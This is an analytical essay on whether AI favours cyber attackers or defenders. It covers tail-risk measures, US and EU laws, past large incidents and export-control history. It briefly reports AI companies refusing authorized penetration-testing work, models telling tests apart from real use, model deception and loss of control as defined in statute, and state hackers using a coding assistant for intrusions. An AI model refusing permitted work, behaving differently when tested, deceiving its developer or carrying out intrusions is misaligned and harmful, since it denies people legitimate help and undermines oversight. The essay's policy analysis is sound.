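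The case for giving everyone the tools at once is the easiest to challenge. In the model, moving from x = 0.1 to x = 0.5 raises the number of usable flaws from 9 to 25, even if users install every fix. The release may still be worthwhile if defenders soon reach 0.9 or beyond, or if attackers already have equally good tools. But if defenders stop at 0.5 because of cost, or if many users don't install fixes, supporters can't justify the extra harm by citing an equilibrium that those users won't reach.

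Paying for safer software doesn't require such a forecast. If a rewritten program prevents attacks next year, it is useful whether AI favors attackers or defenders in 2040. The decision still depends on cost and on whether the new version works as reliably as the old one. Helping small organizations install fixes doesn't require one either, and the table of 100 flaws suggests that this help becomes more valuable as search tools improve. Getting users to install all the fixes removes less than one usable flaw on average at x = 0.1, but 30 at x = 1.

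Most of Withers's seven recommendations would help during the transition. He wants the American government to strengthen ordinary cybersecurity policy and to fund AI research that helps defenders more than attackers. This research is defensive acceleration in Buterin's sense, and the ordinary policies could help organizations that won't benefit from new research for years. He also recommends better tests of what models can do in cyberattacks, which could show whether attackers' tools are improving faster than expected.

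Two of his proposals would slow the spread of dangerous abilities. He wants AI developers to protect their models better against theft, and he wants the government to give the Bureau of Industry and Security enough money to enforce export controls. Better protection keeps defenders from losing their head start early. Export controls would do less against a criminal who can already download a capable open model.

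The other two concern responsibility for harm. Withers wants federal rules to clarify what reasonable care requires of developers and when they are liable for cyberattacks carried out with their models. He also wants international norms on liability for automated cyber operations. Clearer rules could make developers pay for some of the harm that others now bear, and would be useful even if defenders never gained a lasting advantage. But they would do little for a small manufacturer if its attacker used an open model and left no trace of which one.

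## Critical-infrastructure rules and the risk of rare, very large attacks

Governments regulate the security of power, water, healthcare and finance largely because an attack on one company in these sectors can harm many people outside it. When attackers shut down a small manufacturer, most of the loss falls on the manufacturer, but when they shut down a power company, water pumps stop, hospitals switch to generators and shops can't take card payments. Governments most want to prevent harm that is rare, very large, and shared by people who had no say in how well the company protected itself.

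Incident counts are little help in judging the risk of a rare, very large attack. If hospitals report 200 ransomware attacks one year and 150 the next, neither number shows whether a single attack could close all the hospitals at once. Lohn notes that the United States has sixteen critical-infrastructure sectors, with systems so numerous and varied that it is hard to defend them all well. If regulators can't protect everything, they have to decide which failures would be worst.

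The argument for these rules therefore needs a measure of tail risk. The standard one is the exceedance probability, the chance that losses in a given period are larger than a stated amount:

exceedance probability = P(losses in the period > x)

A claim about risk has to state both the period and the amount x before anyone can check or dispute it, as in "a 1% chance of losing more than $10 billion in a year" rather than "a serious risk of catastrophe."

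### An average that improves while the tail gets worse

Suppose AI helps companies prevent many ordinary attacks but also makes a very large one more likely. The numbers here are invented.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary incidents a year, at $1 million each | 1,000 | 700 |
| Loss from ordinary incidents | $1 billion | $0.7 billion |
| Yearly chance of a $50 billion event | 0.1% | 0.5% |
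| Expected yearly loss from that event | $0.05 billion | $0.25 billion |
| Total expected loss | $1.05 billion | $0.95 billion |
| Chance of at least one such event in ten years | 1.0% | 4.9% |

Expected loss falls by $100 million a year, but the yearly chance of losing more than $10 billion is five times as high. Someone who defines the balance by average losses will say that AI has helped defenders, while someone who defines it by the chance of losing more than $10 billion will say that AI has helped attackers, even if they agree on every number in the table. In almost every year, the published statistics will support the first person, because they will show 30% fewer incidents and no catastrophe.

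If a dollar lost in the $50 billion event counts as w ordinary dollars, the two situations are equally bad when 1 + 0.05w = 0.7 + 0.25w, so w is 1.5. Anyone who thinks a dollar lost in a catastrophe is more than 1.5 times as bad as an ordinary dollar lost will take the second view and prefer the situation before AI.

There are good reasons to give a very large attack some extra weight. After an ordinary attack, a hospital can send patients to the next town and hire outside specialists to restore its systems. If every hospital in the region is down, the next town can't take the patients and there aren't enough specialists. But the right weight is a matter of judgement, and someone who chooses 1.2 and someone who chooses 3 will disagree about this example without either being wrong.

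### Harm definitions in California and New York

Some AI laws state the amount of loss they are concerned with. California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and puts most of its duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the text. It defines a "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's model will materially contribute to one of two outcomes in a single incident:

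- death of, or serious injury to, more than 50 people
- more than $1 billion in damage to, or loss of, property

The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; evading the control of its developer or user; or, with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision", carrying out a cyberattack or doing something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it.

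New York's RAISE Act now uses the same definition, but it started with a different one. Governor Kathy Hochul thought the bill imposed broad duties without being specific enough, so she agreed on changes with the legislature before signing the first version in December 2025. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports that she signed the amendments on March 27, 2026, and that they take effect on January 1, 2027. The amended text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, adds that a fall in the value of equity doesn't count as property damage, so a $5 billion drop in the value of a company's shares after an attack wouldn't count toward the threshold.

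Both laws came after SB 1047, a stricter California bill. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024 over concerns that it could stifle innovation, according to Morgan Lewis' *New York Seeks to Raise the Bar on AI Regulation* (2025). The table compares SB 1047's definition, from the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), with the two later definitions. The first New York version comes from the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025).

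| | People harmed | Damage | Cyberattacks that count |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | "Mass casualties", with no number | At least $500 million | One attack or a series on critical infrastructure, if the model carries it out or gives precise instructions |
| RAISE Act, first version | 100 or more killed or seriously injured | At least $1 billion | Criminal conduct by a model without meaningful human intervention |
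| SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act | More than 50 killed or seriously injured | More than $1 billion | A single incident in which the model acts without meaningful human oversight |

The table includes only SB 1047's rule for infrastructure. The bill also covered crimes by models acting with "limited" human oversight, and other harms of similar severity.

The last column may matter more than the dollar figures. If a gang used a model's step-by-step instructions to break into a payment processor and destroyed $3 billion of property, SB 1047 would have covered the attack, provided the processor counted as critical infrastructure. SB 53's cyberattack clause would not, because people directed the attack. If AI agents attacked 400 hospitals on their own and did $2 million of damage to each, the $800 million total from a series of attacks would have been enough under SB 1047. That total is below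 SB 53's $1 billion threshold, and 400 break-ins may not count as a single incident anyway.

The word "property" narrows the definition further. Most of the cost of a long blackout comes from work people can't do and goods they can't sell, and a court might not treat lost business as lost property. Destroyed data could count, because property can be intangible under both current laws.

SB 53 also sets a baseline, which in the terms used for open-weight releases is a pre-AI one. It excludes risk from information that is publicly available in much the same form from a source "other than a foundation model". A developer can therefore cite a textbook, but not a rival's chatbot, to show that its model added nothing. SB 1047 excluded only the models it covered from the comparison, so a developer could have cited a smaller model that gave the same information.

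These definitions set x in the formula but don't include a probability, so the developer has to decide how likely a loss above x must be before the risk is "material". SB 53 requires large developers to publish how they set their own capability thresholds, what safeguards they apply and what their assessments found, but it doesn't set a maximum acceptable chance of catastrophe or ban a release that exceeds one. SB 1047 and the first version of the RAISE Act would have prohibited releasing a model that posed an "unreasonable" risk of critical harm, a stricter standard that also has no numerical limit.

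### European duties without a catastrophe figure

Two European Union laws from 2022 regulate infrastructure rather than AI models. Neither defines catastrophe by financial loss or number of deaths. The first, the cybersecurity law NIS2, applies to listed kinds of organization and to any organization that a government has identified as critical under the second law, according to the European Union's *EU Directive on Cybersecurity* (2024).

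NIS2 requires these organizations to take "appropriate and proportionate" security measures. Prighter's *Cybersecurity risk-management measures and reporting obligations* reproduces the proportionality test, which takes account of an organization's size, its exposure, and the likelihood and severity of incidents, including their effects on society and the economy. Likelihood and severity are the two parts of an exceedance probability, but NIS2 has no rule for combining them. The minimum measures include incident handling, backups, disaster recovery, crisis management and supplier security.

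The second law is the Critical Entities Resilience Directive, or CER. It aims to keep essential services running through natural and man-made hazards, whether accidental or intentional, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the application of Article 13(5) of Directive (EU) 2022/2557* (2026). It leaves cybersecurity to NIS2. Governments decide which organizations are critical by how much disruption an incident would cause. The European Union's *Article 7 Significant disruptive effect* (2022) lists the criteria, including how many people use the service, how far other sectors depend on it, how severe and long the effects could be, and the organization's market share.

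These criteria describe the conditions that produce very large losses. An electricity network that has never had a serious incident still qualifies because of what would happen if it failed. A ranking by past incidents could place that network below a frequently attacked company with a small market share and no dependent sectors, even though an attack on the company is unlikely to become a national emergency.

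The European Union's *Article 13 Resilience measures of critical entities* (2022) requires critical organizations to prevent incidents and protect their premises, for example with fences and perimeter monitoring. The definition of resilience in the European Union's *Article 2 Definitions* (2022) also covers absorbing an incident and recovering from it. This broader definition matters for rare, very large attacks because the length of a power cut may affect the total loss more than the number of substations attackers get into.

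European Union law does use a monetary threshold in one place, an implementing regulation that specifies when certain digital companies, such as cloud providers, must treat an incident as significant. One trigger is a direct loss to the company of more than €500,000 or 5% of its annual turnover, whichever is lower. Companies use this threshold to determine when to report, and it is far below $1 billion because its purpose is early warning.

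### Near misses

The laws also differ in whether they collect evidence about near misses, such as an intruder reaching the controls of a power station before someone noticed. Very large losses are rare, so investigators learn much of what they know about them from near misses.

CER defines an incident as an event that disrupts an essential service or could significantly disrupt one. Critical organizations must send a first notice within 24 hours and a detailed report within a month, according to a European Parliament summary. Eduverse's *Cybersecurity risk-management measures and reporting obligations* lists similar deadlines for NIS2: 24 hours, 72 hours and one month.

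SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" and the amended RAISE Act gives them 72 hours, but both define the term narrowly. It covers harm from a catastrophic risk, death or injury caused by stolen weights or loss of control of a model, and a model deceiving its developer in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. If an AI agent took over a water utility's controls and an engineer disconnected it before it caused harm, the developer might not have to report the incident.

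The first version of the RAISE Act would have covered more of these cases, because it counted malicious use, theft of model weights and failed safeguards whenever they gave "demonstrable evidence" of a higher risk of critical harm. When New York's lawmakers replaced that version, they made the definition of harm more specific but gave up much of the information that would help people estimate how likely that harm is.

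### The largest losses so far

NotPetya is the usual benchmark for a large cyberattack. In June 2017 Russian military hackers hid destructive software in an update to a Ukrainian accounting program. The software spread by itself through connected networks and wiped computers around the world, including at the shipping company Maersk and the drug maker Merck. The White House put the total damage at about $10 billion.

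Three later events show other ways many victims can depend on one system. In 2024 criminals attacked Change Healthcare, which processes medical claims for much of the United States, and its owner, UnitedHealth, reported costs of about $3 billion. The same year, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. The insurer Parametrix estimated that the accident cost the largest American companies $5.4 billion. In 2025 an attack stopped production at the car maker Jaguar Land Rover. The Cyber Monitoring Centre, a British nonprofit, estimated that it cost the UK £1.9 billion and counted more than 5,000 affected organizations.

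| Event | Estimated loss | Whose losses the estimate covers |
|---|---|---|
| NotPetya, 2017 | $10 billion | Victims worldwide |
| Change Healthcare, 2024 | $3 billion | The owner |
| CrowdStrike update, 2024 | $5.4 billion | Fortune 500 companies, without Microsoft |
| Jaguar Land Rover, 2025 | £1.9 billion | The British economy |

The estimates aren't comparable, since each covers a different group. The Change Healthcare figure leaves out pharmacies and doctors who couldn't get paid for weeks, and the CrowdStrike figure leaves out small companies and all companies outside the United States. Still, cyber events already cause losses above $1 billion without much help from AI, and no known event has come close to $50 billion.

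### What insurers' scenarios assume

For anything larger, analysts have to use scenarios. *Business Blackout* (2015), published by the insurance market Lloyd's of London and the University of Cambridge, describes an attack on power companies in the northeastern United States. The attackers plant malicious software in the companies' control rooms and physically damage 50 generators, leaving 93 million people without power. The estimated cost to the American economy is $243 billion, or more than $1 trillion in the most severe version.

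In 2023 the two organizations published another scenario, an attack on a major financial payments system. They estimated it would cost the world economy $3.5 trillion over five years. That figure is a weighted average of three versions of the scenario, with costs ranging from $2.2 trillion to $16 trillion.

These figures estimate the losses if the attacks happened. The blackout estimate depends on attackers damaging 50 generators at once and on how long repairs take. The loss would be far smaller if the software damaged only five, or if operators disconnected the rest in time. The $3.5 trillion is lost economic output over several years, so it isn't comparable with NotPetya's $10 billion. Very little of it might count as property damage under SB 53.

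The scenarios help companies find dependencies they haven't noticed, but judging whether a rule is worth its cost also requires a probability. If the yearly chance of the $243 billion blackout is 1%, the expected loss is about $2.4 billion a year, but at 0.01% it is about $24 million.

Insurers' behavior is some evidence that they take the risk of rare, very large attacks seriously. Since March 2023, Lloyd's has required standalone cyber policies sold in its market to exclude state-backed attacks that seriously impair a country's ability to function. The reason may be that insurers think such attacks are likely, or only that they can't estimate the probability and would all have to pay at once. Either way, uninsured companies and the public would bear much of the loss, which gives governments a reason to take an interest before such an attack happens.

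Insurance rules can also overlook rare, very large losses. European insurers generally have to hold enough capital to survive all but the worst year in 200, which means losses have a 0.5% chance of exceeding that capital in any given year. An insurer that looks only at that level can ignore the $50 billion event in the first example while its chance is 0.1%, however large the loss.

### Why a short record can't settle the question

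Human heights have a thin tail, because nobody is ten times as tall as average. Cyber losses seem to have a heavy tail, so a single event can cost more than thousands of ordinary ones together. A common model for such losses is a power law. If the smallest loss in the data is m, the chance that an incident costs more than x is:

P(loss > x) = (m ÷ x)^α

A smaller α means a heavier tail. When α is 1, losses ten times as large are a tenth as common. When α is 1 or less, the theoretical average is infinite, and the average of recorded losses tends to keep rising as the record gets longer and includes bigger events.

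Small differences in α are hard to detect in ordinary incidents but have a large effect on catastrophes. Suppose 1,000 incidents a year each cost at least $1 million, and researchers have good data on 100 of them.

| | α = 1.0 | α = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected number above $10 million, out of 100 | 10 | 6 |
| Expected number above $100 million, out of 100 | 1 | 0.4 |
| Yearly chance of at least one above $50 billion | 2% | 0.2% |

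Chance could easily turn 6 large incidents into 10, so 100 cases aren't enough to tell reliably which of the two values of α is right. Yet a $50 billion event is almost nine times as likely under one value as under the other. The formula could also be wrong for very large losses, since losses can't grow forever and the largest attacks may work differently from ordinary ones.

Studies of real data have fitted different distributions to breach sizes. *Heavy-Tailed Distribution of Cyber-Risks* (Maillart and Sornette, 2010) found that the number of personal records lost in a breach followed a power law with an α of about 0.7. *Hype and Heavy Tails* (Edwards, Hofmeyr and Forrest, 2016) found that breach sizes were described well by a log-normal distribution, whose tail eventually becomes thinner than a power law's, and found no increase in the size or frequency of breaches over a decade. Both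 studies counted records rather than money, so neither settles how large a loss from a power cut could be.

Waiting for more evidence doesn't help much. If the yearly chance of a $50 billion event is 0.5%, a regulator would need about 600 years of data to have a 95% chance of seeing one. Thirty years without such an event are compatible, at 95% confidence, with any yearly chance from zero to 9.5%. AI also makes the older years less relevant, because attackers in 2005 didn't have the tools they have now.

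### AI and attacks on infrastructure

There is good evidence that attackers use AI, but much less that they have used it to cause physical damage. The second *International AI Safety Report* relies partly on AI companies' own security analyses for its evidence that attackers use AI.

In the best-documented case from 2025, Anthropic reported in November that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, against about thirty targets, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80–90% of the work, and said the attackers succeeded in a small number of cases. The model's output also included passwords that didn't work. The purpose was espionage, so the case is evidence that AI can speed up the break-ins that sabotage would also require, but not that it can carry out the sabotage.

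The case also raises a question about SB 53's cyberattack clause. People chose the targets and approved the attack's progress at a few points. If a similar operation did $2 billion of damage, lawyers could dispute whether those approvals were "meaningful human oversight". On one reading, the clause would not cover an attack if the attacker had approved its progress a few times.

A destructive attack on Polish energy companies followed in December 2025. CERT Polska, the national incident response team, reported that the attackers hit more than 30 wind and solar farms and a plant that heats the homes of nearly half a million people. They damaged control equipment and cut off communication with some sites, but the farms kept generating electricity and the heat stayed on. In the same campaign, the attackers used a program to wipe computers at a manufacturer, and CERT Polska suspected that a language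 model had written part of it. Writing such a program is one of the easier parts of an attack, so AI probably made little difference to the outcome.

The harder parts of attacking critical infrastructure may be becoming feasible, since Claude Mythos Preview has completed Cooling Tower, AISI's undefended simulation of an industrial control system. But one simulated plant can't represent thousands of real ones with different equipment.

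### The skeptics' case

Some experts think policymakers worry too much about cyber catastrophes. Thomas Rid, a political scientist, wrote in *Cyber War Will Not Take Place* (2012) that no cyberattack had killed or injured anyone or damaged a building. Lohn reports that many still consider cyber effects small and reversible. The field is unsettled, and the 48 propositions he reviews include both "low-impact reversible effects" and the claim that attacks might lead to catastrophe.

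The attack on Ukraine's power grid in December 2015 supports the skeptics. It was among the most sophisticated attacks on infrastructure up to that point, and it left about 225,000 customers without electricity for a few hours. Workers drove to the substations and switched the power back on by hand. Plants also have mechanical safety devices that don't depend on software. To do lasting damage, an attacker usually needs to know how a particular plant works, as Stuxnet's creators did.

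Rid's observation is out of date in one respect. In 2025 a London hospital trust confirmed that a ransomware attack on a blood-testing company had contributed to a patient's death. One death is far from a catastrophe, and the more important reply is that the record is too short to show how rare catastrophes are. Thirty years without a $50 billion event rule out such events happening every few years, but barely distinguish a yearly chance of 0.1% from one of 0.5%. The chance of seeing no such event in 30 years is 97% in the first case and 86% in the second.

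The difficulty of causing physical damage is a stronger argument because it offers a reason for the lack of catastrophic attacks so far. AI could weaken this argument by helping attackers learn how a plant works from stolen manuals and diagrams, but nobody has shown this in a real attack. The argument also applies less to finance and healthcare, where attackers can cause widespread disruption without breaking machinery, as criminals did when they stopped medical payments across the United States.

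Bruce Schneier made a different objection in a 2010 essay on worst-case thinking. He argued that if people only have to imagine a terrible outcome, they can justify any policy or its opposite. For example, someone could cite the risk of a nationwide blackout to demand a ban on AI models that might help cause it, or to demand their immediate release because defenders might fail to stop it without them.

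This is a good objection to scenarios without probabilities. It works less well against exceedance probabilities, because those can show that a rule isn't worth having. Suppose a rule costs $150 million a year. If it cuts the yearly chance of a $50 billion event from 0.5% to 0.1%, it saves $200 million a year on average and is worth having even if catastrophic losses get no extra weight. If it only cuts the chance to 0.4%, it saves $50 million, and a supporter has to count catastrophic losses at three times their face value. If the chance starts at only 0.05%, even eliminating it would save just $25 million, and a supporter would have to count those losses at six times their face value.

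The skeptics are right that supporters rarely provide such numbers. The conclusion here depends on whether the figure is 0.05% or 0.5%, which no one can currently measure. A regulator can still favor rules that would be worth their cost under several plausible estimates, and be more reluctant to adopt expensive rules that would be worth it only under the highest estimate.

### What tail risk implies for developers and operators

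AI developers can make a catastrophic attack less likely by protecting their model weights, refusing harmful requests and watching for misuse. Infrastructure operators can also make one less likely by blocking attempts, and they can limit the damage if an attack succeeds.

Suppose an attack on a power company has a 0.5% chance of success each year, and a successful attack causes a ten-day blackout that costs $5 billion a day. If one developer's safeguards cut the chance to 0.4%, the expected loss falls by $50 million a year, but a successful attack still costs $50 billion. If the power company instead keeps spare equipment and practices running the grid by hand, it might restore power in two days. The attack would still have a 0.5% chance of success, but the blackout would cost $10 billion. The expected loss would fall by $200 million a year, and the chance of losing more than $10 billion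 from such an attack would fall to zero.

The comparison depends on the invented numbers, and spare transformers may cost more than a developer's safeguards. But faster recovery also helps no matter what caused the blackout, while a developer's safeguards don't stop an attacker who uses another company's model, an open model or no AI at all. The European approach of preparing for all hazards therefore suits a regulator who is unsure how much AI adds to the danger or how long the transition period will last.

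Operators won't do enough of this voluntarily. If the power company in the example is worth $2 billion, its owners can lose at most $2 billion of the $50 billion, so they have little reason to pay for protection against the rest. The same is true of an AI developer whose model contributes to the attack. The amended RAISE Act allows penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, down from $10 million and $30 million in the first version. These penalties are for breaking the law's own rules, such as by failing to report an incident, and they are tiny compared with the losses in its definition of catastrophe.

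Developers still have duties that operators can't take over, because one model can help attackers everywhere at once. The share of harmful requests a system blocks is a poor guide to the risk of rare, very large attacks, because a system that blocks 99.9% of them may still fail to stop the skilled, patient attackers who could cause a catastrophe. Good test results are also weaker evidence than they used to be. The *International AI Safety Report* warns that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so dangerous capabilities could go unnoticed before release.

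A developer that shuts down its model to stop one attack could also leave every utility that relies on the model less protected, like the hospitals that shared one closed service. SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut down their models completely and to consider whether doing so could disrupt critical infrastructure.

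## Why the debates stall and how to tell which kind of disagreement it is

The five policy arguments rely on different measures, so people can describe the same release in opposite ways without anyone being wrong. Suppose a developer publishes the weights of a new model, and everyone accepts the following invented numbers. Attackers would succeed in 10,000 intrusions a year if no such model existed, but after the release they succeed in 12,000 in the first year, then 11,500, 10,000, 8,500 and 7,000 as defenders learn to use the model. The yearly chance of a catastrophic attack rises from 0.1% to 0.3%. The cost of a successful intrusion falls from $20,000 to $5,000 for attackers, and the cost of preventing one falls from $100,000 to $20,000 for defenders. If this developer had held back, another would have published a comparable model four months later.

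| Measure | Effect of the release | Side that gains |
|---|---|---|
| Intrusions in the first year | 2,000 more | Attackers |
| Intrusions in the first year, counting only the four months before the comparable model | About 667 more | Attackers |
| Intrusions over five years | 1,000 fewer | Defenders |
| Intrusions over five years, discounted at 10% a year | About 188 more | Attackers |
| Intrusions in the fifth year | 3,000 fewer | Defenders |
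| Attackers' cost divided by defenders' cost | Rises from 0.20 to 0.25 | Defenders |
| Yearly chance of catastrophe | Rises from 0.1% to 0.3% | Attackers |

The second row assumes that once the comparable model is out, intrusions are the same with or without this release. The developer then can't credit the release with the fall in later years, and the release raises even the five-year total by 667.

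Discounting means counting a later gain or loss for less than a present one. At 10% a year, with the first year at full weight, the yearly differences add up to:

2,000 + 1,500 ÷ 1.1 + 0 − 1,500 ÷ 1.1³ − 3,000 ÷ 1.1⁴ ≈ 188

Discounting reduces the weight of the prevented intrusions more than that of the extra ones, because the prevented ones come later. At any discount rate below about 8%, the release still reduces the weighted total of intrusions.

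Defenders' costs fall by 80% and attackers' by 75%, so the cost ratio moves toward defense. But the release also cuts the cost of an intrusion from $20,000 to $5,000. A criminal who expects to take in $10,000 from it would have lost $10,000 before the release and now gains $5,000. More attacks are worth attempting, so intrusions can rise in a year when the ratio improves for defenders.

Two other measures don't help compare releasing a model with withholding it. The model would get the same capability test score either way, and publication gives defenders no lead time.

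### Four kinds of disagreement

A disagreement is about definitions if the contradiction disappears when each person replaces "the balance" with a specific measure. In the example, one person can say that intrusions will rise by 2,000 in the first year and the other that they will fall by 1,000 over five years, and both are right. They may still want different policies, but they no longer disagree about what will happen.

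In a disagreement about facts, people use the same measure and expect different numbers. Each can name an observation that would prove them wrong. For example, if there were 9,000 intrusions in the fifth year instead of 7,000, the five-year total would be 1,000 higher than without the release, and supporters who rely on that total would have to change their minds. Someone who can't name such an observation is probably arguing about something other than the facts.

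People who accept every number in the table and still recommend different things disagree about values. One way to find the disagreement is to ask each person how many ordinary intrusions they would accept to avoid one catastrophe. Over five years, the release prevents 1,000 intrusions and raises the chance of a catastrophe by about one percentage point. These effects balance if a catastrophe is as bad as 100,000 ordinary intrusions. On these two measures, someone who answers 20,000 should support the release, and someone who answers a million should oppose it.

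Values also affect how much each victim's losses count. Suppose 8,000 of the original 10,000 intrusions hit large companies and 2,000 hit small organizations. By the fifth year, large companies suffer 4,000 and small organizations 3,000. The total has fallen to 7,000, but anyone who thinks an intrusion at a small organization is more than four times as bad as one at a large company will think the situation has got worse. Part of that judgement is factual, since researchers can measure how long a clinic stays closed after an attack compared with a bank, but how much to care about the clinic's patients is a question of values.

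The discount rate can hide either kind of disagreement. One person may use 10% because they care less about later intrusions. Another may care equally about every year but think there is a 9% chance each year that the forecast stops holding and intrusions return to 10,000. Both get 188 more intrusions, but only the second person would change their mind if someone showed that the forecast was reliable.

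Other disagreements are about who bears the burden of proof. In these, both sides say the evidence is inconclusive, and each thinks this supports its own position. In a 2024 summary of their paper on open models, Kapoor and colleagues ask researchers who warn of risks to show marginal risk, and ask policymakers to examine the effects of regulation, especially while authoritative evidence of that risk is lacking. This puts much of the burden on people who want restrictions, whereas Amodei's proposal for mandatory testing puts more of it on developers.

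To see whether this is the problem, one can ask both sides what they would do if they never got any more evidence. Their answers often depend on which mistake they think is worse. If publishing a harmful model is nine times as bad as withholding a beneficial one, the developer should publish only when the chance of harm is below 10%. If the two mistakes are equally bad, it should publish when the chance is below 50%. Two people who weigh the mistakes in these different ways will disagree about the release even if they both put the chance of harm at 30%.

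Most real disputes combine several of these kinds of disagreement. It makes sense to ask first which measure people are using, because until they name one, it is hard to tell whether they expect different events or just count the same events differently.

### How export controls caught defensive tools

One export control shows how much trouble a definition can cause among people who largely share an aim. After the Arab Spring, it emerged that repressive governments were using Western software to spy on dissidents. According to *Wassenaar Export Controls on Surveillance Tools* (Hinck, 2018), Britain and France responded by negotiating new controls through the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 41 countries that coordinate export rules for weapons and for goods with both civilian and military uses. In 2013 the group added tools related to "intrusion software" to its list, which meant companies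 would need a license to sell such tools abroad.

The definition covered software designed to avoid detection or defeat a computer's protections. The software also had to extract or modify data, or change a program's "standard execution path" so that the program would run instructions from outside. Members controlled products specially designed to create, deliver, operate or communicate with intrusion software, and the technology for developing it. They left intrusion software itself uncontrolled, apparently to let researchers keep exchanging samples of malicious software.

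Bratus, Capelis and colleagues (2014), in *Why Wassenaar Arrangement's Definitions of Intrusion Software and Controlled Items*, objected that the definition of intrusion software described a technique rather than its purpose. Their examples included Detours, a Microsoft library that changes how programs run so that engineers can monitor and patch them, and BlackIce, an early Windows firewall that changed the operating system's execution path during installation. The controls also covered tools that automatically generate attacks, which researchers use to decide which flaws to fix first.

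The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed the US version in *Wassenaar Arrangement 2013 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2015). The proposal covered unpublished research on vulnerabilities and products that companies use to test their own networks. Exporters would have needed a license to send these to any country except Canada, and officials would normally have refused licenses for products with zero-day capabilities. The bureau said it didn't know what impact the rule would have and asked for comments.

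The Bureau of Industry and Security received almost 300 comments on the rule, according to its later *Information Security Controls* (2021). Many commenters said the rule would make legitimate security work harder and could cripple research. An opinion piece in The Hill argued that the original wording would have required licenses for nearly anyone whose defensive work involved an export.

Privacy International's *Export controls and the implications for security research tools* reports that the officials who drafted the control suggested, in discussions with the group, that they had never intended to catch legitimate research tools. Bratus and colleagues wanted to protect dissidents too, and proposed instead controlling "exfiltration software", roughly programs that send out other people's data without permission. Their definition would cover spyware, and it would not cover Detours merely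 because it changes how a program runs. But it would miss a program that only wipes computers, so it would be a poor definition for a government trying to prevent sabotage.

American negotiators failed to get narrower wording in 2016 but succeeded in December 2017. The new text covered software specially designed for "command and control" of intrusion software, and exempted products limited to basic software updates. It also exempted technology exchanged to report vulnerabilities or respond to incidents. Symantec's director of government affairs told CyberScoop that this was good progress, but the definition of intrusion software was still much too broad. The United States published its rule in October 2021, almost eight years after the original agreement.

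A law that restricts AI models by their hacking ability could repeat the mistake, because attackers and defenders use many of the same techniques. Writing the permitted uses into the rule, as the 2017 exemptions did, could partly solve this. That works better for a supplier who knows the customer than for a developer who publishes model weights to everyone.

### Who counts as a defender

The 2021 rule also had to address who counts as a defender. It lets companies export the controlled items to most countries without applying for a license, but it restricts government buyers in many countries and private buyers in a smaller group of countries that the United States considers a security concern. Within that smaller group, it treats banks, insurers, medical institutions and subsidiaries of American companies more favorably. A private water company isn't on that list, though it can still receive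 items for reporting vulnerabilities or responding to an incident.

The exemption doesn't apply if the exporter has reason to know that someone will use the item against a system without its owner's permission. Under this test, a red team that a company hires to break into its own network counts as defensive. A developer that judges only the text of a request may treat the same team as attackers. The law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Examining Anthropic’s proposals for regulating open AI models* (2026) says that AI companies regularly refuse to help with such work even when the tester has written authorization. It suggests tiered access with accountability.

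Another dispute is over who counts as a defender. Rohlf (2025), in *The definition of cyber "defense"*, complains that AI policy discussions often use "defenders" only for the staff who monitor systems and handle incidents. He wants to include the engineers who find and prevent flaws before anyone uses the software. He thinks AI has much more potential to help defense than offense, and that people will be convinced of this only if they use the broader definition.

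Counting more people as defenders can change the measured balance even if nothing else changes. Suppose a security team spends $2 million and stops 100 intrusions, or $20,000 each, as in the table. Engineers spend another $1 million using the model to remove flaws that would have led to 200 more intrusions. If the engineers count as defenders, the average cost of preventing an intrusion is $10,000, and the ratio after the release is 0.50 instead of 0.25. The ratio from before the release would have to be recalculated the same way, so the broader definition doesn't necessarily show a larger improvement.

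Rohlf is right that leaving out the engineers undercounts the benefits of AI. Whether defense gains more once they are included is still a factual question. The answer depends on how many flaws the engineers remove and how many new ones AI adds to the code.

### Commercial and national interests

The debates may instead stall because people understand each other well enough but want different outcomes. The law firm Mishcon de Reya describes the charge that Anthropic's proposals are regulatory capture, the use of regulation to burden competitors. Critics who make this charge say safety and China are pretexts for testing requirements that only large companies can afford. Anthropic replies that the tests should apply above a capability threshold and exempt smaller developers. Mishcon de Reya considers this the right structure but doesn't think AI companies should set the thresholds alone.

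It also argues that Anthropic's concern about China is over which state has powerful models, since the company sells its own to the American government. That may be good American policy, it says, but "it is not a safety argument". Defining the cyber balance more precisely won't resolve a conflict between states that each want the advantage.

The Wassenaar case gives some evidence on both explanations. Interests explain the industry's position well, since Symantec and FireEye sold products that the rule might have covered. BSA (2017), a software trade group, joined an industry coalition in welcoming the new negotiations. Interests explain the civil-liberties groups' position less well, because those groups had no products to protect. The Electronic Frontier Foundation criticized the rule, and according to Hinck, human-rights groups joined the industry in opposing the 2015 proposal, even though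 activists had wanted limits on the sale of spyware. The wording gave these groups a reason to object to a control whose purpose they supported.

The definition was probably not the only problem, though, or it would have been fixed sooner. The other 40 members rejected narrower wording in 2016. According to the opinion piece in The Hill, they had already implemented the original controls, so they may have had less reason to reconsider the wording.

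In *Updating the Wassenaar Debate Once Again*, Ruohonen and Kimppa (2019) note that members of the Wassenaar Arrangement decide for themselves how to apply its export controls, which leaves enforcement open to national politics and economic policy. They think the history of these controls is easier to understand as a conflict between security and commerce than as a simple choice between freedom and security. In the United States, the State and Commerce Departments, respectively, have often represented the two sides.

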